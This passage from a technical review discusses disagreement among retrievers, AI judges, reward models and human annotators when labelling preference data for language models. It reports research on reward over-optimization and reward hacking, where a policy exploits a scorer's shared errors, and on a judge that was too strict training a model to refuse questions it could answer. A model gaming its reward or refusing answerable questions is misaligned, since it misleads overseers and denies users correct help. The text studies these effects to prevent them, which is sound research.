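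On one set of image descriptions, CLIP ranked the right picture first for 51.2% of the original queries. Rewriting the queries without feedback from the retriever raised this to 52.5%, and the matched rewriter raised it to 55.1%. The advantage was smaller with a stronger retriever, VLM2Vec, where the figures were 70.5%, 71.0% and 71.3%. It was also small when Meng and colleagues tested CLIP on out-of-domain material, where the figures were 72.9%, 73.2% and 73.6%. Relabelling for the right retriever therefore doesn't remove the need for training queries that resemble users' queries.

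When the retriever is unknown, it is safest to label the candidates with at least two dissimilar retrievers and store every score. If the rewriter can take a tag naming the retriever, the team can train it on each retriever's own pairs without discarding any over disagreements. If it has to write one query for any retriever, it is better to train on the pairs on which the retrievers agree, plus some disputed pairs settled by gold labels or human judgements. Either way, the team should reserve another retriever for testing only.

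The corrected losses are most useful for inherited data, such as a published file of chosen and rejected rewrites that doesn't record the passages they were meant to find. Nobody can rescore those pairs properly, and using a loss that allows for wrong labels is better than trusting every label equally. Such a loss mostly protects against scattered errors, so the rewriter still needs a small test with the new retriever before it goes into use.

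## Disagreement between AI judges and reward models

Preference data for chatbots mostly compares whole answers, and the scorer is usually a language model rather than a retriever. Some developers use an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers. Others use a reward model, which is trained on earlier preference data to give each answer a numerical score. Two such scorers can differ on which answer is better, just as two retrievers can differ on a query rewrite.

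### From GPT-4's scores to preference pairs

UltraFeedback, an open dataset from 2023, is the best-known early example. It contains answers sampled from 17 language models, including GPT-4, to more than 60,000 prompts from public datasets. GPT-4 scored the answers on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair became the chosen one. But GPT-4 often gave both answers the same score, which made the choice arbitrary, as Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Data Is the Algorithm*. People agreed with UltraFeedback's preferences only 59% to 68% of the time.

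Later datasets reused both the method and the pairs. AIR, a 2025 method, also has a language model score several answers per prompt, but it favours pairs with high scores and a moderate gap between them. Other datasets rely on human ratings or deliberately planted errors. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep their preference data private, so outsiders can check only the open datasets.

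### Checking five datasets with a reward model

Djuhera and colleagues rescored five open datasets with FsfairX, a reward model built on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. For each pair, they checked whether FsfairX also gave the recorded winner the higher score.

| Dataset | Size | Where the labels come from | Pairs on which FsfairX agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 272,898 pairs | Several older datasets, including UltraFeedback | 70–80% |
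| ORPO | 44,218 pairs | Several older datasets, filtered for high-scoring chosen answers | 70–80% |
| UltraFeedback | Over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4's scores | About 75% |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Average human ratings | 70–80% |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | Over 55,000 pairs | Bugs inserted into working code | Higher than the others |

FsfairX therefore reverses between a fifth and a third of the labels in the first four datasets. Under the bell-curve model used for retrievers, a reversal rate of 20% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.8 between the two scorers' margins, and a rate of 30% corresponds to about 0.6.

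Arbitrary labels inflate these rates. Suppose GPT-4 gave both answers equal scores in 20% of UltraFeedback's pairs (an invented figure), making the labels on those pairs arbitrary. FsfairX would reverse about half of those labels by chance, or 10% of all pairs. If it reverses 25% of all labels, the other 15 points come from the 80% of pairs in which GPT-4 scored one answer higher, a reversal rate of about 19% among those pairs.

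FsfairX, which Djuhera and colleagues call independent, was trained partly on UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback pairs too. This overlap probably made FsfairX agree with the recorded labels more often, so a reward model that had never seen UltraFeedback might contradict even more of them. Djuhera and colleagues also scored TuluDPO and ORPO with a second reward model, Skywork. Its margins had a similar overall distribution to FsfairX's, but that doesn't show whether the two models contradicted the labels on the same pairs.

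The code dataset is different because its labels don't depend on anyone's taste. Its makers created each rejected version by inserting a bug into working code. A reward model still scores some of the pairs almost equally, because the two programs do the same thing and differ only in their comments.

### Removing the disputed pairs

The agreement rates don't show whether FsfairX or the original label is right when they disagree. Djuhera and colleagues looked for indirect evidence by training models with DPO on each dataset twice, once on all the pairs and once without the pairs whose labels FsfairX contradicted. They used versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

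| Dataset | Llama, all pairs | Llama, disputed pairs removed | Qwen, all pairs | Qwen, disputed pairs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 54.0 | 54.9 | 59.6 | 60.5 |
| ORPO | 52.1 | 53.0 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 51.4 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| HelpSteer2 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 57.0 | 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 50.2 | 50.6 | 58.1 | 58.8 |

All ten averages rose, by 0.5 to 1.5 points, even though the models trained on less data. The gains are small and reported without error bars, but it is unlikely that all ten rose by chance. The benchmarks mostly test mathematics, code and knowledge against known answers, so the gains don't just reflect FsfairX's own preferences.

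The result still doesn't prove that the disputed labels were wrong. If the two answers in a pair were about equally good, the label carried little information, and removing the pair would mostly remove noise. Djuhera and colleagues only tested deleting the disputed pairs. Reversing their labels would have been a sharper test, because if FsfairX was usually right about them, training on the reversed labels should have worked better than deletion.

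Filtering by the size of FsfairX's margin worked less well. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset with human labels, keeping only the pairs with margins above the 60th percentile lowered Llama's averages on two groups of benchmarks from 63.5 to 63.2 and from 39.2 to 37.7. Removing only the contradicted pairs raised the original averages to 64.0 and 39.6. The margin filter also discarded more than half the data, which may explain part of the loss.

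Agreement with a reward model isn't enough to build a good dataset, either. When Djuhera and colleagues selected pairs from all five datasets by this test alone, Llama averaged 51.7, compared with 54.0 on unfiltered TuluDPO. Their full recipe, which also selected for prompt quality and task balance, raised the average to 56.0. Without the reward-model test, the same recipe averaged 52.9.

### Judges that favour their own family

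An AI judge can come from the same model family as the model that wrote the answer, a source of disagreement with no clear counterpart among retrievers. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects the verdict. Four open families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5, each supplied a judge and answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw text it had written. Every judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order, which gave 9,312 verdicts. An answer got a full point for winning in both orders and half a point if the two verdicts conflicted.

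To measure favouritism, Awuni and colleagues compared different judges' scores for the same family's answers. Comparing one judge's scores across families would mix favouritism with differences in quality. For example, Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers an average of 0.620 points and the other families' answers 0.460, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly, so much of the 0.160 gap reflects quality.

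| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.084 |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.076 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.034 |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points (calculated from unrounded figures). The first method would have missed this for Yi, whose judge gave its own family slightly less support than it gave the others because Yi's answers were the weakest of the four.

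Quality doesn't seem to explain the remaining differences. On pairs where two human annotators agreed, controlling for their verdict barely changed the family effect. Familiarity may explain more. On average, the judges gave each word piece in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave to those in other families' answers. In a statistical model, controlling for this predictability shrank the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect, because a judge might also find good writing more predictable.

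If a dataset always compares an answer from Qwen with one from Yi, judges from each family will tend to favour their own family's answers, and many close pairs will reverse. UltraFeedback has a related weakness, because GPT-4 scored its own answers alongside those of other models. Awuni and colleagues tested only open models, so their results don't show how much GPT-4 favoured its own answers.

### Reversals within one judge

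Awuni and colleagues also swapped the order of the two answers, and the judge's choice changed in 55.4% of comparisons. The rate was 78.8% for Gemma, 53.4% for Yi, 47.3% for Llama and 42.1% for Qwen. These rates measure how often a judge disagrees with itself, so they don't directly measure how often two judges disagree.

Random inconsistency can't explain a rate above 50%. Suppose a judge picks the answer it really prefers with probability $p$ each time, whatever the order. The chance that its two choices differ is

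$$2p(1-p)\le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Now suppose instead that it ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability $q$. Its two choices then name different answers with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2$$

This is at least one half, and it equals 78.8% when $q$ is about 0.88. Gemma's rate is therefore what we would expect from a judge that ignores content and picks the first answer 88% of the time. Across all four judges, the first answer won 77.8% of the time.

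Position bias can make two judges appear to agree. If two judges favor the same position and each choose the answer there 88% of the time, they will choose the same answer in about 79% of cases when both see the answers in the same order, a reversal rate of 21%. If one of them sees the opposite order, the reversal rate is 79%. Neither rate measures how the judges evaluate the answers.

To measure disagreement between judges, a developer should therefore run each judge in both orders and compare them only on pairs where both are consistent. This can leave very little data. Gemma was consistent on 21.2% of pairs and Qwen on 57.9%, so at most 21.2% would remain for comparing the two. Some of Gemma's consistent choices are probably due to chance. A judge that picks the answer in one position 88% of the time, regardless of content, would choose the same answer in both orders on about 21% of pairs.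 Position can't fully explain Gemma's choices, though, because it wouldn't make Gemma favour its own family's answers.

FsfairX and similar reward models don't have this problem, because they score each answer separately. Newer judges may also be more consistent. In the shopping study described earlier, Gemma 4 chose consistently on most of the pairs left after filtering, though Qwen3.5 rarely did. A judge's consistency evidently depends on the model version and the task, so it has to be measured for each new judge.

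### Changing the judges on a panel

Even after Awuni and colleagues combined judgments from both orders of the candidates, the outcome depended on which models judged. Their reference was a balanced panel with one judge from each model family. A panel in which one judge shared a family with one of the candidates gave a different outcome in 18.5% of comparisons. Dropping one family from the balanced panel changed between 2.2% and 13.4% of outcomes. Using only Qwen's judge changed 22.1%, and using only Gemma's changed 58.3%.

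These figures compare each judge with a reference panel that includes that judge, which makes agreement more likely, so they aren't reversal rates between two judges. They also seem to include changes from a win to a tie, which would explain Gemma's high figure. Gemma's conflicting verdicts become ties when the two orders are combined, so most of its 58.3% may come from position bias rather than different preferences. A table with separate columns for reversals and ties, like the ones suggested for retrievers, would show how much each contributes.

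Awuni and colleagues also compared the panel with two human annotators, who could call a tie. The annotators agreed on 266 of 400 pairs. The panel matched their verdict on 57.1% of those pairs, while always giving the most common verdict would have matched 42.1%. The panel therefore picked up some of what people preferred, but it was a poor substitute for them, even on pairs where they agreed.

### Votes and stated preferences

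Online votes offer a different test of whether AI preferences match people's. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to Be Real?*, collected 1.17 million answers to 25,978 questions on Zhihu, Quora and Reddit. They compared answers only with others to the same question, because raw votes depend heavily on how many people see the question. For a smaller test set, they picked four answers per question, ranging from low to high vote counts, and asked language models to rank them.

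The models' rankings correlated weakly, if at all, with the votes. The average rank correlation was 0.18 for Claude, 0.00 for Llama, −0.08 for DeepSeek and −0.13 for ChatGPT. All four also picked the most popular answer less often than the 25% expected by chance, though ties may partly explain this. The median correlation for three of the models was 0.258 or −0.258, a value that arises when a judge gives three of the four answers the same score.

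When Zhang and colleagues asked models to write answers that would get more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step explanations. Among real answers, explicit reasoning had a weak negative relationship with votes, while emotional appeal and memorable wording had a positive one. A predictor trained on the models' versions of popular answers did no better than chance on real answers.

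But when Zhang and colleagues showed annotators a model's answer next to a popular human one and asked which they would like or endorse, the annotators chose the model's answer in 60.4% of 134 comparisons (95% confidence interval 52.0% to 68.3%). They thought it looked more human in only 6.7%. An AI judge that prefers carefully reasoned answers could therefore predict side-by-side choices reasonably well even if it predicts votes poorly. Anyone checking a judge against human preferences first has to decide whether to use votes or side-by-side choices.

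### When people agree

Human labels are more reliable when the preference is strong. HelpSteer3 records how strongly each annotator prefers one answer, on a scale from 1 to 3. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) set aside one annotator's verdict at a time and checked whether it matched the others'. They used only cases where at least two other annotators remained and those annotators all preferred the same answer.

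| Average strength of the others' preference | Verdicts set aside | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (1 to 1.5) | 3,236 | 96.35% |
| Medium (between 1.5 and 2.5) | 1,864 | 100% |
| Strong (2.5 or more) | 2,065 | 100% |

These rates measure agreement among people, not how often an AI judge would match them. They also leave out cases where the remaining annotators disagreed, but this explains only a little of the high agreement. *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, by Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, gives about 65% as the typical agreement between two annotators choosing between answers. If any two of three annotators agree 65% of the time, then when two agree, the third matches them 73% of the time. HelpSteer3's annotators, or the pairs they judged, must therefore be unusually consistent.

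Developers can use these strength ratings to test an AI judge. If the judge disagrees with people mostly on weak preferences, many of the disputed pairs are probably close calls. If it disagrees just as often on strong preferences, it is using a different standard.

### When people are inconsistent

Other human labels change a lot depending on whose ratings count. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, studied two datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. (This PRISM contains people's ratings of AI answers and is unrelated to the reader dataset of the same name.) Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

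Some majorities will change whenever a panel gets smaller, so inconsistent judgement may not explain all of the 18.6%. But Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistency leaned in one direction, and errors like that don't cancel out when more people vote. Shared errors among automatic scorers cause the same problem.

A person's label might not reflect a settled preference. Some people have no opinion but answer because the form requires it. Others form an opinion on the spot, and it depends on the wording or on what they happen to notice. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people may choose A over B when they compare the two directly, yet give B the higher score when they rate each one. This reversal means that ratings and direct comparisons can produce different preference pairs from the same annotators.

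Consistency doesn't prove that a label is good. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each could give the same answer every time and still contradict the other. Removing inconsistent annotators wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because both would remain. Clearer instructions would help more than a larger panel.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that many datasets don't reliably record which person gave each label. Without that information, later users can't check whether an annotator contradicted themselves.

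### Where the comparison with search breaks down

Reversals work the same way mathematically for retrievers and judges, but disagreements between judges are often harder to settle. In search, a known passage or the choice of retriever usually determines which label to use. Some chatbot answers can be checked similarly, such as a program that has to pass its tests or a sum with one correct result.

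Helpfulness often depends on information that the prompt leaves out. Pitis and colleagues use the question "Why is the sky blue?" One answer explains how light from the sun behaves, and another starts by asking the reader to imagine a flashlight. A science student may need the first and a five-year-old the second. If the prompt doesn't say who is asking, a scorer has to guess, and its overall margin is an average over the possible contexts $z$:

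$$\Delta(x)=\sum_z p(z\mid x)\,\Delta_z$$

Here $\Delta_z$ is the margin between the two answers in context $z$, and $p(z\mid x)$ is the probability that the prompt $x$ came from that context. Suppose the scientific answer leads by 2 for students and trails by 3 for young children (invented numbers). Its overall margin is +0.5 under a judge that assigns 70% probability to students and the rest to young children, but −0.5 under a judge that assigns 50% to each. The two judges label the pair in opposite ways even though they use the same margins for each audience.

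Pitis and colleagues built a dataset of over 20,000 paired examples to test whether reward models can use such context. In each pair, a different context reverses the preference between the same two answers. Without the context, a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose correctly 51.0% of the time, about chance. With the context, it was right 86.7% of the time, and a version trained on examples of this kind reached 98.5%. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write examples meant to be easy once the context is known, so real conversations would be harder.

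Adding context to a prompt can remove some reversals without changing the judge. This works best when the missing information is a fact about the user, such as their age or profession, but it can't settle a disagreement over values. Two people may know who is asking about a risky drug and why, and still disagree about whether a frank answer does more harm than a refusal. A developer who records one person's choice as the preferred answer is also choosing whose judgement the model will learn.

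## Training language models on one judge's labels outside its domain

Models generalize from the labels they are trained on, so a wrong label can affect more than its own pair, and a judge's habit can become the model's habit. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, traced this from single verdicts to the behaviour of the trained model. They used reinforcement learning instead of stored pairs, but the judge still decided which outputs training encouraged.

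### How eleven verdicts removed a category

Yue and Vance trained two models, a Llama and a Qwen with 7 to 8 billion parameters, to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". At a judge's usual threshold, a 50% probability of being correct, so many wrong answers passed that the models never learned to abstain. Yue and Vance therefore raised the threshold. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of the answers the model gave before this training. For a Qwen3.5 judge, this meant accepting only answers it scored above 0.98.

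That judge rejected "Rome" as the capital of the Roman Republic because it gave the answer a probability of only 0.96. Only 17 of the 750 training questions asked for the capital of a former state. Llama answered twelve of them correctly, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, Llama refused to name 98% of the 187 former-state capitals it had previously got right, none of which appeared in training. It still answered for present-day states such as Kazakhstan. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama gave the right answer for 94% of the capitals it had refused to name, so training hadn't erased them.

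Strictness alone explains part of the loss. When random rejections made Llama abstain just as often, it lost 50% of these capitals. To isolate the rest of the loss, Yue and Vance copied a Mistral judge's verdicts and changed only those on the twelve right answers.

| Right answers rejected, out of twelve | Capitals Llama refused | Capitals Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% |
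| 12 | 97% | 76% |

The reward may explain why four rejections harmed Llama so much. If the grader also rejected the five wrong answers, it accepted 8 of 17, or 47%. In that case, a model that treats all former states alike gets more reward by always saying "I don't know."

Evaluating the models with the same judge would hide the problem. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 13% to 45% of the models' right answers about former states. Correct answers would therefore score 0.13 to 0.45 on average, less than the 0.5 for refusing, so the damaged model would outscore one that got every capital right. Overall figures based on the true answers also look normal. Per 100 new questions, models trained with the judges refused 25.5 that they knew the answers to, compared with 26.6 for models trained with random rejections.

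Isolated mistakes spread much less. When a lenient judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that question, but only 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. An error is more dangerous when it follows a pattern the model can recognise elsewhere, such as a topic or style. BM25's preference for repeated words would be such a pattern.

### Preference training in a new domain

Developers also use trained models on material unlike any of their preference data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, tested three such shifts: from summarizing Reddit posts to summarizing news, from answering engineering questions to answering cooking questions, and from refusing requests about cybercrime to refusing requests about violence. They compared DPO with four other preference methods on Llama 3.1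 8B and OLMo 3 7B. GPT-5-nano judged each summary or answer against a human-written one, and a moderation system scored safety.

The original preferences came from people. For the new domain, Karouzos and colleagues made synthetic pairs by always labeling text from a teacher model, Llama 3.3 70B, as chosen and the dataset's original text as rejected, so no scorer compared the two. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's summaries that GPT-5-nano preferred to the human-written ones. "Imitation" means supervised training on example texts.

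| Training | Reddit posts | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Imitation and DPO, human-labelled Reddit data | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| Imitation and DPO, synthetic Reddit data | 90.5 | 62.9 |
| Imitation and DPO, synthetic news data | 95.8 | 78.5 |
| Imitation alone, synthetic news data | 95.7 | 83.4 |

After training on Reddit data from people, Llama scored 31.8 points lower on news than on Reddit. The gap was already 29.0 points before training, and training raised both scores by more than 40 points, so this result is limited evidence that over-specialization causes such gaps, as Karouzos and colleagues suggest. The evidence from OLMo is stronger, because its gap grew from 2.6 points to 30.6 after training it to imitate news summaries and then training it on Reddit preferences with DPO.

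Synthetic data from the same domain as the test helped most. With the same teacher, switching from synthetic Reddit pairs to synthetic news pairs added 15.6 points on news. A tenth of the news data worked almost as well, giving 77.1 after DPO. But Llama did better on news with imitation alone than with imitation and DPO, so its gain came from the teacher's writing, not from the preference labels.

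The other tasks gave mixed results. The models lost little or nothing on cooking questions compared with engineering questions. Imitation training on the cybercrime data barely improved safety on requests about violence. But KTO, a preference method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, raised the safety score on those requests from 32.9% to 70.5% for Llama and from 48.2% to 76.5% for OLMo. Most methods with synthetic data brought Llama's score above 95%, but DPO on synthetic pairs lowered OLMo's score from 95.6% after imitation training to 63.1%.

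The high win rates on news also masked a template copied from the teacher. About 10% of the summaries opened with "The article discusses" and went on to what "the author argues". This template appeared in 10.5% of the teacher's summaries and about 0.2% of those written by people. A measure of variety in meaning fell from 0.24 with Reddit-trained DPO to 0.07 with the synthetic news pairs. GPT-5-nano did not penalise the repetition because it was given one summary at a time and each was fluent.

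GPT-5-nano had also checked the synthetic labels, preferring the teacher's text in 96.5% of a sample of news pairs. Human annotators checked GPT-5-nano's own judgments only on the engineering and cooking questions, where they agreed with it 62% to 80% of the time, about as often as they agreed with one another. Nobody checked its judgments on summaries, where the synthetic data produced some of the largest gains.

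Models trained on engineering answers tended to treat cooking as a problem of heat and fat. Another weakness of the judge, GPT-5-nano, was that it accepted such answers as helpful. When Karouzos and colleagues prompted it to penalise answers written in the style of the wrong field, the engineering-trained DPO model fell from 61.5% to 57.6%, while the one trained on synthetic cooking pairs rose from 75.5% to 79.0%.

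### Labels from a weaker model

In the news experiment, a larger model produced the labels. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied the opposite case, in which a small model labels data for a larger one. Researchers use this "weak-to-strong" set-up as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

Le and colleagues trained a small reward model on half of a preference dataset, using its original labels. They then used the small model to label the other half with probabilities, and trained a larger reward model on those labels. They tested the larger model on the same dataset and on two others with the same broad aim, such as helpfulness. The table shows how often Llama models trained on HelpSteer3 picked the recorded winner, where chance is 50%.

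| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model that made the labels (1B) | 74.0 | 53.0 | 63.9 |
| Large model (8B), small model's labels | 75.7 | 54.4 | 68.7 |
| Large model, small model's labels, Anchor | 77.6 | 61.2 | 71.8 |
| Large model, original labels | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |

The large model beat the small one on all three datasets, but on Anthropic Helpful it was barely better than chance. Le and colleagues suspect that training pulls the model's internal representations towards features peculiar to one dataset. Their remedy, Anchor, keeps a frozen copy of the model from before training and adds a penalty to the loss:

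$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{labels}}+\lambda\,D$$

$D$ is the average squared difference between the two models' final-layer activations on the response text, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The smallest of the three tested values, 0.0001, worked best, so an even weaker penalty might work better. Training took about 14% longer with Anchor.

Across all the transfers between datasets, a large model trained on the small model's labels scored 6.37 points below one trained on the target dataset's own labels. With the source dataset's original labels, the gap was still 5.22 points. The small model's labels therefore added only 1.15 points, which Anchor cut to 0.23. Most of the loss came from training on a different dataset, so better labels for the source data would not have recovered it.

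Not all of the disagreement between labels is error, because the datasets follow different standards and UltraFeedback's supposedly true labels are GPT-4's. Anchor can also fail. A large Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3 with Anchor scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful, below the 59.4% of the small model that labelled its data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses several weak labellers and learns how much weight to give each, without true labels from the new domain. In most cases, it gave the most weight to the labeller that was best in that domain.

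### Reward over-optimization

Training can move a model's answers outside the material that a scorer handles well, even when the domain stays the same. The more strongly training optimizes for high scores, the more it favours answers that the scorer overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. They had this model label 100,000 comparisons and used most of them to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized answers for a small model's score and checked those answers with the large model.

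The large model's score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted the large model's score $R$ with two formulas. One is for best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and the other is for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

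Here $d$ measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constant $\alpha$ reflects the early gain, and $\beta$ reflects the growing harm from the scorer's errors. Under best-of-$n$, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results.

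DPO has the same problem even though it trains no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and similar methods when GPT-4 judges quality.

### Ensembles and the errors they share

An obvious defence is to combine several reward models, so that one model's errors alone can't make an answer win. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest, and taking the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-$n$ sampling, ensembles improved final quality by up to about 30% over a single model, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the training labels were flipped. Using the lowest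 score or the penalised average also stopped quality from declining. But the labels were flipped at random, so the flips gave the five models no common pattern to learn.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and found a smaller benefit. They summarized Reddit posts with best-of-$n$ sampling and counted how often the selected summary beat one from the unoptimized model. Summaries selected by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds and 90% for five that also differed in their pretraining.

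Ensembles of reward models still failed where every member made the same mistake. About 8% of the answers in one preference dataset were lists, but after reinforcement learning with an ensemble, roughly half of the language model's answers were lists. In another experiment, summaries doubled in length. The members had all learned to overrate lists and long summaries, so averaging their scores didn't help.

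*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) gives a formula for this limit. If $J$ judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth only $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent judges. Pairs that share a query lose value in the same way. In one set of tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. If their errors were equally large, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 1.8.

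They also prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Suppose every judge adds one point to any answer written as a list. The scores would be the same if lists really were one point better, so no analysis of the scores can tell the two cases apart. Disagreement between judges reveals only their individual errors, so finding a shared error requires outside evidence, such as a known answer or a human check.

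The benefit of averaging several judges' scores can be modest. In one experiment, a small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems, and at least one answer was right for 36.7% of the problems. Choosing the answer with the highest average score from five judges gave a right answer for 10.0% of the 120 problems, which was 2.8 percentage points better than using a typical single judge (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8).

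*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) also found that several evaluators produced a smoother reward than one, but with long training the true accuracy on mathematics still fell while the reward kept rising. Yue and Vance's results on the capitals of former states did not improve when they replaced the single judge with a majority vote of five. At the strictest setting, the vote rejected ten or eleven of the twelve right answers, and the two trained models refused to name 85% and 95% of the capitals they had known.

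### Automatic labels and human audits

The best argument for automatic labels is that they are cheap and consistent. A scorer with fixed settings can label a million pairs by the same standard, while human annotators often disagree. Training on automatic labels also reduces in-domain accuracy only slightly. When the training and test data came from the same dataset, the large models that Le and colleagues trained on a small model's labels averaged only about one point below those trained on the original labels.

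Models trained on automatic labels can even score higher than those trained on human ones. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a Qwen model with half a billion parameters learned from 30% of the human preferences on four Reddit advice forums and labelled the rest for larger models. The larger models averaged 55.8 and 56.6 with two ways of using its labels, compared with 53.9 with human labels. But a preference model built for the same forum data gave these scores, so this too is an in-domain result, and no person judged the answers.

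The argument for human audits is that scorers share errors. Afrin and Shihab show that detecting such errors requires outside evidence. For example, a judge that saw one summary at a time missed the template in the news summaries, which someone reading many of them would notice. Correcting a few labels can also make a large difference. In a less strict test by Yue and Vance, Llama refused 90% of the questions about former-state capitals when the grader rejected all twelve right answers. It refused 5% when the grader accepted those twelve and gave the same verdicts on everything else.

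Finding those labels is harder. A random audit of 100 of the 750 training questions would, on average, include one or two of the eleven wrongly rejected answers, and about one audit in five would include none. Checking only disputed verdicts would also miss many, because when one judge rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three judges also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. Sorting the verdicts by topic would work better, because eleven rejections out of twelve on one topic would stand out.

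Even careful human labelling doesn't solve the problem of a new domain if the labelled examples come from elsewhere. Le and colleagues measured a 5.22-point loss with original labels, most of them human. The money for an audit is therefore best spent on examples from the domain where the model will be used.

### A procedure for automatically labelled data

These findings support four steps, though the evidence for them is uneven.

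| Step | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Record the scorer, its settings, its training domain and both scores with each pair | None | Whether such records improve later training |
| Re-score a sample with an unrelated scorer | In the audit of five DPO datasets, removing pairs that a second reward model contradicted raised all ten benchmark averages | Whether an unrelated scorer works better than a similar one |
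| Have people check the disputed pairs and some of the agreed ones | Yue and Vance set twelve verdicts by hand, which moved refusals between 90% and 5% | Whether an audit would find such verdicts without knowing where to look |
| Evaluate with a scorer that made none of the labels | Eisenstein and colleagues compared related and unrelated evaluators | How often this exposes errors that most scorers share |

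The first step takes almost no work, and the others depend on it. For the second, choosing a judge from another model family does not guarantee more independent errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) reports that, contrary to expectation, a Gemma judge and a large Qwen judge had more similar errors than two Qwen judges of different sizes. The study tested only six set-ups, but as with retrievers, measuring the overlap in errors is safer than inferring it.

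The evaluator in the last step should be unrelated to both the labels and the training data. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensembles overstated their success. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which had not seen those preferences, revealed more cases in which further training made the answers worse. The evaluator should also be unrelated to the model that wrote the training texts. *Preference Leakage* (2025) reports that a bias arises when the two are related, and that this bias is common and hard for judges to detect.

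When the correct answers are known, a developer can also test the model before and after training without a judge. Yue and Vance found that their model had lost answers about capitals by counting how often it said "I don't know" to questions it had answered correctly before training. A developer has to count these refusals separately for each kind of question, because the overall refusal rate of Yue and Vance's model looked normal.
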